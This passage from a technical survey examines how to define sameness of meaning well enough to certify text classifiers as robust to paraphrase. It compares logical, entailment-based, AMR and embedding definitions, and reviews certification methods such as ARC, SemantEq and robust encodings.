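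A tolerance is a relation that is reflexive and symmetric but not necessarily transitive. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) explains that maximal groups of mutually related elements can overlap under a tolerance, whereas equivalence classes never do. If paraphrase is a tolerance, a text could belong to two groups of mutual paraphrases with different correct labels.

### Logical equivalence

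The strictest definition comes from logic. Let $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ be formulas that express $x$ and $x'$. A model assigns objects and relations to the symbols in the formulas, which makes each formula true or false. The two texts are logically equivalent if their formulas agree in every model:

$$x \sim x' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{for every model } M,\;\; M \models \varphi \iff M \models \varphi'.$$

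Philosophers often express the same idea in terms of possible worlds, saying that two sentences mean the same if they are true in exactly the same worlds.

This is an equivalence relation. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) gives a short proof for the relation "one is true if and only if the other is true". It matters that the definition covers all models, because in a single model, such as the actual world, the relation has only two classes, the true statements and the false ones, and "Paris is in France" would be a paraphrase of "Water contains hydrogen".

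In first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", no algorithm can correctly decide for every pair of formulas whether they are equivalent. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a formula is true in every model. An algorithm for equivalence could decide this by checking whether the formula is equivalent to one that is true in every model, such as $\forall x\,(x = x)$.

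The problem is still semi-decidable, meaning that a program that searches for proofs will eventually confirm any equivalence that holds but may run forever on one that doesn't. For this reason, Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009) warn in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* that full first-order logic may be unsuitable. If a successful rewording belongs to $S(x)$, an attacker can in principle prove it, but if it doesn't, the developer may have no way to prove that. Simpler logics avoid this problem. In propositional logic, which only joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", a table of $2^n$ rows is enough to decide equivalence for $n$ basic statements.

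Another objection is that all necessary truths become synonyms, since they hold in every possible world. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) gives an example from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean because its library contains proofs of both. This equivalence depends on the axioms of mathematics. If an interpretation could give "prime" any meaning, one statement could be true and the other false. To be certified under this definition, a classifier that sorts theorems by topic would have to give both statements the same label.

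Necessary truths also matter for ordinary texts, because adding one to a sentence doesn't change when the sentence is true. "The plot is thin, but the cast makes it worth watching, and 5 is prime" is logically equivalent to the same review without its last clause. A sentiment classifier should give both the same label, but few readers would call the longer one a paraphrase of the shorter.

In other respects the definition is too narrow. A logical model can make "Ann is a bachelor" true and "Ann is an unmarried man" false, because pure logic doesn't connect the words. The definition has to include some knowledge of English to connect them.

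### Mutual entailment

Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis add that knowledge as a formula $B$, which contains facts about word meanings and other knowledge that all speakers share. Two texts are paraphrases if each follows from the other together with $B$:

$$(\varphi \wedge B) \models \varphi' \quad\text{and}\quad (\varphi' \wedge B) \models \varphi.$$

"Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if $B$ contains the rule that whatever someone paints is their work. The second sentence doesn't entail the first, because a work could also be a sculpture or a symphony. If $B$ also contained the reverse rule, which might be reasonable in a conversation about painters only, the two would be paraphrases.

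Whether two sentences count as paraphrases therefore depends on the background knowledge $B$, and Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis acknowledge that it may be unclear what $B$ should contain. Paraphrase is an equivalence relation for any fixed $B$, but nobody has written down everything that English speakers know.

To handle ambiguous words, Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis consider accepting two texts as paraphrases if some possible reading of one matches some possible reading of the other. Under this definition, paraphrase is not transitive. "A bomb exploded near the bank" matches "A bomb exploded near the financial institution" on one reading and "A bomb exploded near the riverside" on another, but the last two sentences don't match each other.

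#### Entailment as people judge it

In practice, researchers usually replace logical proof with human judgement. They say that one text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. This likelihood can fall over a chain of inferences. If each step holds with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that seven steps all hold is less than half. Mu (2022), in *Similarity between Units of Natural Language*, finds little consensus on how strong the inference has to be, or on whether it should include what a speaker implies as well as what the words literally mean.

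Judgements about entailment don't match judgements about paraphrase very closely. *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* (Kovatchev, 2022) includes a 2019 study by Kovatchev, Darina Gold and Torsten Zesch. They collected 520 pairs of sentences about education, technology and language. In separate tasks, ten crowdworkers per pair judged whether the sentences had approximately the same meaning and whether each made the other true. The researchers counted a relation as present if at least six of the ten said yes.

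The workers found 160 paraphrase pairs. In 64% of these, each sentence entailed the other. In 28% the entailment ran only one way, and in 8% neither sentence entailed the other. One of the pairs without entailment was "All around the world, girls have higher chance of getting a good school education" and "Girls get a good school education everywhere". The workers mostly accepted it as a paraphrase, although a higher chance of getting a good education doesn't guarantee one.

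The reverse held much more often, as 94% of the pairs in which each sentence entailed the other were also paraphrases. An exception was "Reading the Bible requires studying Latin" and "The Bible is written in Latin". The workers thought that each sentence made the other true, but they did not think the two meant the same thing.

Some of the mismatch is noise. In 36% of the cases where at least half the workers saw entailment, the count was five or six out of ten, so one changed vote could have altered the result. The workers also used a looser idea of entailment than the logical definition. In 72% of the pairs with entailment both ways, they judged one sentence to be more specific than the other, which is odd if each follows from the other. Even so, a certificate based on mutual entailment would probably miss a substantial share of the rewordings that people accept as paraphrases, and an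 attacker could use them.

### Quasi-paraphrase

Rahul Bhagat and Eduard Hovy proposed a looser definition in 2013. As Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning*, report it, a quasi-paraphrase is an "approximate equivalence that conveys similar meanings using different words". Bhagat and Hovy listed 25 operations that produce one, and Zhou and colleagues adapted them into a typology of 24 types. Some types are close to exact, such as changing "did not" to "didn't". Others change the facts:

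| Type | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Relational substitution | That driver is speeding | That car is speeding |
| Addition or deletion | Yesterday | Yesterday evening at 12:30 PM |
| Entailment | A company bought its competitors | A company intends to buy its competitors |

A topic classifier could treat the two versions in the last row alike, but a program that extracts completed takeovers from the news could not.

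This definition comes closest to how people use the word "paraphrase", and many collections of paraphrases follow something like it. Kovatchev notes that one widely used collection accepts pairs with "obvious differences in information content". But no program can test for approximate equivalence until someone decides how much difference to allow. The relation also isn't transitive, because deleting one detail at a time can eventually remove them all. The list of operations is more useful to a certifier than the definition, because a certifier could cover all the texts that a fixed set of rewriting rules generates.

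### Identical meaning representations

A meaning representation is a formula or diagram that records the meaning of a sentence but not its wording. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which linguists introduced in 2013, is a widely used notation. An AMR graph has a node for each concept in the sentence and labelled arrows for relations such as who did what to whom. Active and passive versions of a sentence normally have the same graph.

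Let $g(x)$ be the representation of $x$, and let $x \sim x'$ if $g(x) = g(x')$. This is always an equivalence relation, whatever $g$ is, because equality is one. If a program can compute $g$, membership is decidable too. It even gives a certificate with no further work, since a classifier that sees only the graph has the form

$$f(x) = h(g(x))$$

and must give the same label to all texts with the same graph.

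Computing the right graph is difficult because in practice $g$ is a trained parser, which makes mistakes. If the definition of $\sim$ uses the parser's output, the certificate is valid but leaves out every paraphrase to which the parser gives a different graph. If the definition instead uses the graphs an expert would draw, the certificate requires a proof that the parser's output matches the expert's graph for every wording.

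Even perfect graphs would not match human judgement exactly. AMR ignores tense, so "the cast makes it worth watching" and "the cast made it worth watching" have the same graph. It has separate concepts for buying and selling, so "Ann bought the car from Bob" and "Bob sold the car to Ann" have different graphs. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis write that "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" and "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" would ideally share one formula, but they point out that the second sentence could describe an unfinished bridge. A notation must give the two sentences either the same formula or different ones, whereas a human reader can judge them "almost the same".

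### Closeness of sentence embeddings

Engineers often treat two texts as paraphrases if their embeddings $e(x)$ and $e(x')$ point in nearly the same direction:

$$x \sim x' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \cos\big(e(x), e(x')\big) \ge \theta.$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A test based on the cosine is fast and always gives an answer. It also defines a region of vector space that can be used in a proof, although verifying a region of vectors is not the same as verifying a set of sentences.

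Texts can have a high cosine similarity with very little entailment between them. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), the answers of four language models each had an average cosine above 0.99 with reference summaries. But an entailment model found entailment for only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers and classed 86% to 90% as neutral, meaning neither entailed nor contradicted. The paper interprets the high cosines as skilful paraphrasing, but the entailment results make that doubtful. Since the averages are above 0.99 for all four models, the measure may hardly distinguish one answer from another.

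### Why small rewordings add up

A similarity threshold is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. With a cosine threshold of $\theta = 0.9$, neighbouring vectors can be up to about 26° apart. Two steps in the same direction can cover 52°, which gives a cosine of 0.62, and four can cover 103°, which gives −0.23, lower than the cosine of vectors at right angles.

The same can happen with a reader's sense of "roughly the same". Here is a chain of small changes to the film review:

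| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | The plot is thin, but the cast makes it worth watching. |
| 1 | The plot is thin, but the cast makes it watchable. |
| 2 | The plot is weak, but the cast makes it just about watchable. |
| 3 | The plot is weak, and even the cast makes it only just watchable. |
| 4 | The plot is weak, and even the cast can hardly make it watchable. |

A lenient reader could accept each line as a paraphrase of the one above it, even though the first line recommends the film and the last one doesn't. If a classifier labels the first and last lines correctly, its label must change somewhere between them, so at least two neighbouring lines have no certificate under this reader's definition.

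Language models can produce such drift by themselves. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B translated a news item between English and Thai. The original said a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, the text said a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, it said a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it.

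Drift was much slower through French than through Thai. Chains that mixed several languages and models also drifted quickly. In one chain with four intermediate languages and two models, only about 5% of the statements in the text still agreed with the original after ten rounds. When Mohamed and colleagues asked models to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly in English while preserving their full meaning, accuracy still fell steadily over 100 rounds. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better.

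Other experiments found less drift. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), most models' paraphrases became less similar to the original at the first step and then stayed about as similar in later steps. Many chains alternated between two wordings, and the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, preserved similarity best.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that a chain's behaviour depended heavily on randomness. When a model always chose the most likely next token, its chain soon entered a short cycle, such as "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When GPT-4o mini sampled tokens according to their probabilities, between 66% and 76% of chains were still producing new sentences in steps 451 to 500, though the new wording may not have carried new meaning. In the translation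 experiments, however, accuracy fell further as randomness increased, and with almost no randomness it stabilised after two rounds.

Geng and colleagues also report an example in which Llama turned "We begin with a prologue" into "The story commences with a prologue" and then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue", without returning to the original. So "is an output of this paraphraser" isn't a symmetric relation, even when each output looks like a fair paraphrase of its input.

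Even if random chains of paraphrases usually stay close to their starting point, a similarity threshold isn't transitive, because an attacker can steer each step towards a different label.

### How accurate the automatic judges are

People can't check every text in $S(x)$, so any practical test for mutual entailment must be automated. Most such tests use an entailment model, a neural network that classifies whether the first of two texts entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

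In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) describe a November 2026 test of whether a model could tell if a given proposition belonged to a given sentence. They used sentences from Wikipedia that people had split into propositions. The model was right for 92.8% of 4,567 pairs. It accepted 98.1% of the propositions that belonged to the sentence, 16.0% of those taken from other sentences in the same document, and 10.5% of those from unrelated documents.

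Many of these false acceptances were understandable. Given a sentence about an actor that began with "He", the model accepted "Timothée Chalamet is an actor", which was true in the document but did not follow from the sentence alone. Definitions like this made up 5% of the propositions the model should have rejected. It accepted 43% of them and 11.7% of the rest.

This tests entailment in only one direction, since a proposition usually contains only part of what its sentence says, so the 92.8% accuracy does not apply to paraphrase. A paraphrase test would run the model twice, once in each direction, which would probably catch some of the false acceptances.

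In a smaller test on 48 sentences, Li, Wu and Cui also tried to replace the entailment model with geometric comparisons of embeddings, but failed. The cosine between a sentence and a proposition was about 0.68 to 0.71 whether or not the proposition belonged to the sentence. A sentence's embedding was also far from a weighted sum of its propositions' embeddings. A standard correction to the embeddings helped a little, but the corrected cosine had a correlation of only 0.30 with the entailment model's scores.

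Entailment models do worse on other kinds of text. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) reports that an entailment model recognised paraphrases with 85% accuracy on 400 hand-labelled dialogue items, while a GPT-4 model reached 98%. A likely cause, described in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), is that entailment models learn from complete, well-formed sentences, but answers to questions are often fragments. In one test, the models gave answers with the same meaning an average similarity of only 0.29.

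A language model used to judge sameness of meaning may be right even when it disagrees with people. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), human raters gave the top score of 5 to a pair of sentences, one mentioning an "islamist identity" and the other an "islamic identity". A language model gave the pair 4.5, because the first word refers to a political ideology and the second to a religion. An attack on a news classifier could exploit that difference.

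#### From pairs to groups

Judges also have trouble forming consistent groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a popular method that sorts a model's answers into classes by mutual entailment. It notes that sameness of meaning is transitive in principle, but that the entailment model sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. The model's judgments are therefore not strictly transitive, so they do not determine a unique set of classes. The paper reports that this caused no noticeable problem in practice, which is plausible for short answers to factual questions.

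*VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that process images and text, restores transitivity by linking every pair of texts judged to entail each other and treating all texts connected by links, directly or indirectly, as one group. A single wrong link between two groups therefore merges them. Two groups of ten texts have 100 pairs between them, so if the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each pair, independently of the others, the groups would merge 63% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$).

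*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with those made by a person. A language model, an entailment model and an embedding method all scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 means perfect agreement, and none was clearly best.

Researchers who need reliable paraphrases now combine several judges. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) kept a rewording of a question only if it satisfied both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini and passed an entailment test in both directions. A third model wrote the rewordings, so no model judged its own work. Strict filters like this suit test sets, where losing some good paraphrases does little harm. A certificate must cover those paraphrases too, because an attacker may use any that the filter rejects.

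A certifier who relies on a judge therefore has to choose whether the certificate is about meaning or about whatever the judge accepts. If the judge only approximates meaning, its mistakes leave gaps in a proof about meaning. A proof about what the judge accepts avoids these gaps, but it makes sameness relative to one observer.

### An exact definition in formal mathematics

Formal mathematics offers an example of an exact definition of sameness of meaning. Programs now translate large amounts of mathematics into Lean, and someone has to check that each translated statement means the same as a trusted version. Plain logical equivalence is useless for this check, because a prover that can prove two theorems separately can also prove them equivalent, even if they are unrelated. Stronger provers make the problem worse because they can do this for more unrelated pairs.

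*SemantEq*, from October 2026, instead defines a set of allowed steps from one statement to the next:

- Logical rearrangement, such as turning "A and B" into "B and A".
- Rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from Lean's library, such as replacing "$n$ is even" with "2 divides $n$".
- Changing variables, for example by applying a statement about all numbers to a particular number.
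- Weakening, for example by dropping one of two claims joined by "and".

Two statements $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent if a chain of such steps leads from $P$ to $Q$ and another leads from $Q$ to $P$. This is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because a chain with no steps leads from any statement to itself, symmetric because swapping $P$ and $Q$ leaves the definition unchanged, and transitive because a chain from $P$ to $Q$ joined to one from $Q$ to $R$ is a chain from $P$ to $R$. Every step preserves truth, so equivalent statements are also logically equivalent.

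Chains cause no drift here because the definition also requires a chain back. A chain from $P$ to $Q$ can lose information by weakening the statement, but then no chain from $Q$ to $P$ should be able to recover it. Unrelated truths are also harder to add. "Every natural number is at least 0" is logically equivalent to the same statement with "and every number equals itself" added, but without library theorems, no chain leads from the shorter statement to the longer one. Allowing library theorems weakens this protection. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues admit that some of these theorems could connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent, so their programs make extra checks.

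They tested a search program on 1,303 pairs of statements. It accepted no pair labelled different, and it found 65.6% of the equivalent pairs. An earlier method, BEq+, found 61.8%, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were labelled equivalent. The labels are somewhat biased towards the new program. A review changed 102 of them from equivalent to different, and 88 of those pairs were reviewed because the programs had failed to accept them. With the original labels, the new program still made no false acceptances, but it found only 51.4% of the equivalent pairs.

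Proofs written by a language model showed the need for a strict definition. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote valid proofs in both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104 pairs that were not equivalent. An audit that checked whether each proof used only allowed steps accepted none of them. With the best prompt, the same audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%).

This definition is well suited to certificates in one respect, because anyone can check a chain once somebody has found it. But failure to find a chain doesn't prove that none exists, so membership is not decidable by this method. The definition also depends on a library of agreed equations, which plays the same part as $B$ in the definition of Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis. Mathematicians have written such a library for Lean. English has dictionaries and databases of synonyms, but no collection of exact rules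 for when one phrase may replace another.

### The film review under each definition

The table compares the original film review with the paraphrase "Strong performances rescue a film with little story" and with the version that has "barely" before "worth". The answers for human readers and for embeddings are estimates.

| Definition | "Strong performances…" | "…barely worth watching" |
|---|---|---|
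| Logical equivalence without background knowledge | different | different |
| Mutual entailment given $B$ | depends on $B$ | different |
| Mutual entailment as readers judge it | borderline | different |
| Quasi-paraphrase | same | different |
| Identical AMR graphs | different | different |
| Cosine above a threshold | depends on the threshold | probably same |

Under pure logic, the original and the paraphrase differ in meaning because they share no content words, so a logical model can make one true and the other false. They also differ under AMR, because a cast and a performance are different concepts. Embeddings probably place the "barely" version closer to the original than they place the paraphrase, since it changes only one word. A similarity threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would then also accept the "barely" version, which nearly reverses the original's meaning.

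Mutual entailment is the hardest case. Suppose that, under $B$, "little story" means a thin plot and rescuing a film means making it worth watching. The paraphrase then entails the original, but the original doesn't entail the paraphrase, because a cast can make a film worth watching through charm or fame without strong performances. A reader who overlooks this possibility will judge that each sentence entails the other.

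Relaxing the definition to accept entailment in one direction, as crowdworkers in effect did for 28% of their paraphrases, would also admit sentences that change the meaning. For example, "barely worth watching" literally entails "worth watching", but not the other way round, so the relaxed definition would accept it as a paraphrase.

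## Certifying a declared set of rewrites

A developer can list permitted rewrites in advance and certify a classifier against them without a general definition of sameness of meaning. The simplest example is a list of synonyms, but richer sets can include changes of length and word order. Someone still has to confirm that the permitted rewrites keep the meaning, and the certificate does not cover paraphrases outside the set.

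### Rewriting rules

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, introduced a small programming language for such sets. A rule $T = (\varphi, f)$ consists of a match function $\varphi$, which picks out the stretches of text that the rule can change, and a replace function $f$, which lists the possible replacements. A specification

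$$S = \{(T_1, \delta_1), \ldots, (T_n, \delta_n)\}$$

allows at most $\delta_k$ uses of rule $T_k$.

Suppose one rule replaces "thin" with "slight" or "weak", and another replaces "worth watching" with "worth a look". If each rule can be used once, the film review has three possible wordings in the middle and two at the end, so $S(x)$ contains six texts. Three of them have 12 words instead of 11, so no synonym list could produce them.

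The rewrites apply to separate stretches of the original text, so no word can be part of two rewrites and no rule can act on the output of another. This prevents the drift that comes from paraphrasing a paraphrase, but it also excludes many harmless combinations of rewrites.

If the set is small, a computer can certify it by running the classifier on every text in it. A 56-token review has at most 68,002 variants if an attacker can delete four stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") and replace two words with synonyms. But a 300-character text has more than 20 billion variants if the attacker can delete four characters and mistype one. The 2020 method trains more robust networks but checks them by listing every variant, so it gives no certificate for sets of that size.

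### How the proof avoids listing the set

A year later, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) added a proof method called ARC. As an LSTM reads a text, it keeps a vector, called its state, that summarises the text so far. Two variants with the same opening words therefore have the same state until they diverge, and ARC computes that state once. When many variants have different states, ARC encloses them in a box, as in interval bound propagation.

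Let $u$ record how many times each rule has acted so far, and let $B_j(u)$ be a box that contains every possible state after the first $j$ words of the original. The last word may be unchanged, or it may be the end of a stretch that some rule replaced. If rule $k$ replaces $s_k$ words at a time, the box is

$$B_j(u) = \text{LSTM}\big(x_j,\, B_{j-1}(u)\big) \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{k} \text{LSTM}\big(f_k(x_{j-s_k+1}, \ldots, x_j),\, B_{j-s_k}(u - e_k)\big).$$

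Here $k$ runs over the rules that match the words ending at position $j$, $u - e_k$ means one fewer use of rule $k$, and $\sqcup$ gives the smallest box containing both arguments.

For the film review, all six variants begin with "The plot is", so they share one state. The next word leads to two boxes, one for "thin" and one that covers "slight" and "weak". Both continue through "but the cast makes it", and each can end with "worth watching" or "worth a look". ARC joins the four final boxes and checks that every point in the result gets the label "positive".

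Two rules that can each be used at most once have four possible usage records, so an 11-word text needs at most 44 boxes after the starting state. The number of boxes grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of variants can grow exponentially. However, joining boxes loosens the bounds. For example, joining the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 12 gives the interval from 1 to 12, most of which was in neither original interval.

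Zhang and colleagues tested ARC on short film reviews from SST-2. They kept some of the rewrite sets small enough to list in full, so they could measure the true share of reviews that the network gets right under every permitted rewrite. The table gives this share and the share that ARC could prove, for a standard LSTM and for one they trained to make the proofs succeed.

| Permitted rewrites | Standard: true | Standard: proved | Trained for proof: true | Trained for proof: proved |
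|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stop-word deletions, 2 synonyms | 68.9% | 4.6% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 duplicated words, 2 synonyms | 55.1% | 0.5% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| 2 stop-word deletions, 2 duplicated words | 65.2% | 1.2% | 74.6% | 69.4% |
| Film-review phrases, 2 synonyms | 71.0% | 21.0% | 77.1% | 74.2% |

The standard network was far more robust than its certificates showed, mostly because the bounds were loose. Training the network for certification removed most of that looseness and also made it more robust, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by 1.6 to 4.4 points.

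The proofs also worked for sets far too large to list. With up to five duplicated words and five synonyms, the largest set contained about $10^{10}$ texts, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the test reviews. Certifying the whole test collection took 3.6 minutes on average.

All these networks were small. Zhang and colleagues also handled bidirectional LSTMs and Tree-LSTMs, which follow a sentence's parse tree, but not encoders such as BERT. BERT processes all the words together, so it has no running state that variants could share. Interval bounds are also too loose for a network that deep.

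### Which paraphrases the rules can express

Each ARC rule replaces a fixed number of words with a fixed number of words. This format suits contractions, set phrases and swaps of neighbouring words, but it is awkward for changes of clause order. To turn "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" into "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia", a rule has to match the entire eight-word sentence, and a nine-word sentence needs another rule. Once a rule has rewritten the whole sentence, no other rule can replace a word in it with a synonym. The rule's author could add every combination to the list of replacements, but that would bring back the enumeration ARC is designed to avoid.

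Changing active to passive has the same problem. A rule that turns "The cast rescues the film" into "The film is rescued by the cast" must also identify the subject, verb and object. The language allows any yes-or-no test as the match function, so the rule could call a parser, but the parser's mistakes would then affect which texts belong to $S(x)$. The passive can also change the meaning. "Two languages are spoken by everyone in the room" suggests that everyone speaks the same two, while "Everyone in the room speaks two languages" does not.

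A rule that swaps two branches of a parse tree would express reordering clauses more naturally, but ARC's published equations for trees cover only deleting, duplicating and replacing words.

The paraphrase "Strong performances rescue a film with little story" is in the declared set only if somebody listed it as a replacement for the whole review. Anyone who thought to list it could test the model on it directly.

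### Who vouches for a rule

The proof shows that the label is constant over the set, but only the rule's author can justify treating the texts in the set as equivalent. Some of the rules above clearly change the meaning. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, stop-word deletion can turn "They are at school" into "They are school". The rule imitates a typing error, so it isn't meant as a paraphrase.

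The film-review rules come closer to paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues wrote them after looking through the most frequent phrases in the training reviews. One rule treats "this is" and "it is" as interchangeable, and another does the same for "the movie", "this film" and "a film". A third deletes "one of" from phrases such as "one of the most". Deleting it strengthens the claim but hardly ever turns praise into criticism. Whoever writes such a rule only needs to be sure that the correct label stays the same, which is easier than being sure that the meaning does. A rule written for sentiment may therefore change the correct label in another task.

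*Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) defines 60 rules for rewording mathematical statements, such as replacing "if P then Q" with "whenever P, Q" or "abelian group" with "commutative group". Each rule has conditions that block it in risky contexts and a reference supporting the claim that it preserves meaning. The rules leave formulas unchanged.

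This care limits coverage. Only 14 of the 60 rules matched anything in a collection of 185 undergraduate theorems, and 37 matched something in 244 competition problems. None of these studies measured the share of real paraphrases that the rules cover. A developer could estimate that share by collecting paraphrases from people who have not seen the rules and counting how many belong to $S(x)$. The share is probably tiny for free rewording, because a single unlisted change puts a text outside the set.

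### Finite lists with a named assumption

A developer can also list the rewrites in a set one by one instead of generating them from rules. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a paper from the company Ascendr, takes this approach for search systems that find documents by comparing embeddings. Each certificate is a file for the proof checker Lean. It contains the data, a proof about the data and a list of the proof's assumptions, so an outsider can recheck it without access to the language model.

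For each text $x$, the developer declares a list $G_{\text{inv}}$ of edits that preserve the meaning and a list $G_{\text{sig}}$ of edits that change it. With $e(x)$ for the embedding, scaled to length 1, the certificate records the largest move caused by a harmless edit and the smallest caused by a meaningful one:

$$R_{\text{inv}}^2 = \max_{x' \in G_{\text{inv}}} \|e(x') - e(x)\|^2, \qquad R_{\text{sig}}^2 = \min_{x' \in G_{\text{sig}}} \|e(x') - e(x)\|^2.$$

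The theorem concerns only the harmless edits. If $d$ is the embedding of any document, also of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\langle e(x), d\rangle - \langle e(x'), d\rangle| \le \|e(x) - e(x')\| \le R_{\text{inv}}.$$

So if a document's similarity to the query exceeds the search threshold by more than $R_{\text{inv}}$, searching with any listed paraphrase also returns that document. This holds even for documents not yet indexed, which is the main advantage over testing the list.

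The bound is loose, however. Two embeddings with a cosine of 0.9 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.45$ apart. If even one listed paraphrase is at that distance, the guarantee covers only documents that clear the threshold by more than 0.45, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

#### The gap between harmless and meaningful edits

Koomullil also checks whether $R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2$ is positive, that is, whether every meaningful edit moves the embedding further than every harmless one. The theorem doesn't require this, but without it no distance threshold can separate the two lists.

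In the first pilot, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Three other language models checked them and agreed unanimously on 95%. The gap was positive for 29.7% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and for 19.6% with an open model, far below the targets of 80% and 60% Koomullil had set in advance. Both encoders' embeddings changed a lot when a sentence was restructured but only a little when a single "not" was added, much as one would expect with the film review and its "barely" version.

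A breakdown for the OpenAI model shows that the result depended on the kinds of edit. Koomullil made the breakdown after seeing the main result, so it is exploratory.

| Harmless edits | Meaning-changing edits | Questions with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals, punctuation | Different name | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | Different name | 91.3% |
| Spacing, capitals, punctuation | Negation | 86.5% |
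| Free paraphrase | Different name | 84.7% |
| Free paraphrase | Changed detail, such as a date | 45.0% |
| All types | All types | 29.7% |

A developer can therefore get a much better result by declaring only mild edits, but those are the edits an attacker needs least. Adding a paraphrase can only raise $R_{\text{inv}}$, and adding a meaningful edit can only lower $R_{\text{sig}}$, so lengthening either list can only shrink the gap. The 29.7% figure applies to a list of 25 paraphrases and a list of 15 meaningful edits, and an attacker may do better with a paraphrase that isn't on the list.

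A second pilot used 64 paragraphs with a median length of about 110 tokens. The gap was positive for all 64 with the OpenAI model and for 63 with the open one. But the median gap with the OpenAI model was suspiciously large at 0.39, which means that for half the paragraphs even the closest meaning-changing edit had a cosine of about 0.8 or less with the original. That is a large drop in similarity for one changed name or date in a paragraph of that length, which suggests that many of the edits altered more than one detail.

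A positive gap also did not make the search results stable. Paraphrasing a paragraph changed the set of the ten best-matching documents in 63% of cases with the OpenAI model and 73% with the open one. The figures for short questions were 81% and 85%. Much of the set usually stayed the same, with an average overlap of about 80% for paragraphs. But a system that uses the top ten would often receive different evidence.

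#### What the paraphrase oracle leaves unproved

The certificate rests on an assumption, named ParaphraseOracle, that both lists are correct. An oracle is a judgement that the proof takes as given, such as the verdict of an entailment model. The Lean file also assumes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard theorem whose proof somebody can add later. Koomullil acknowledges that mathematics can never remove the paraphrase assumption, and asks developers to support it with labelled examples and to recheck it every quarter and whenever they change the paraphraser.

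Naming the assumption lets an auditor know what to question. In the pilots, the evidence for it was agreement among three language models. If all three miss the same subtle difference, they will agree, and the certificate will be wrong about meaning even though its arithmetic is correct.

Even with a perfect oracle, the list would leave out most paraphrases, which is a larger problem. The assumption requires only that the listed texts be paraphrases. With 25 entries, the list covers 25 wordings out of an enormous number.

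### Canonical forms

A developer could convert every text to a standard form before classifying it, rather than list paraphrases. If $\alpha$ is the conversion, the classifier $f(x) = g(\alpha(x))$ gives the same label to all texts with the same standard form, just as a classifier that takes only AMR graphs as input does. This holds for any $g$, however large, because the proof doesn't depend on how $g$ works. The difficulty is in designing $\alpha$ so that paraphrases get the same standard form.

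*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) certifies classifiers against a declared set of typos. The attacker may put one typo in every word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under these rules. The method converts each text to a code before classifying it. A good conversion needs stability, so that all versions of a text get the same code or one of very few codes, and fidelity, so that the code keeps enough information for the classifier to do its job.

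Jones and colleagues built the conversion by linking any two of 100,000 common words that can produce the same typo. "At" and "aunt", for example, can both become "aut". Giving each connected group of words one code is the most stable option, but "at" and "about" then share a code because a chain of links joins them, even though they have no typo in common. A second version merges groups only when the gain in stability outweighs the loss of information. A misspelt text can then have several possible codes, but usually few enough for a computer to try them all, and 66% of SST-2 reviews had only one.

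The table gives average accuracy over six language tasks. For the first two systems, the last column comes from an attack that tries only some of the typos, so it is an upper limit. For the other two, it is exact.

| System | No typos | Worst-case typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
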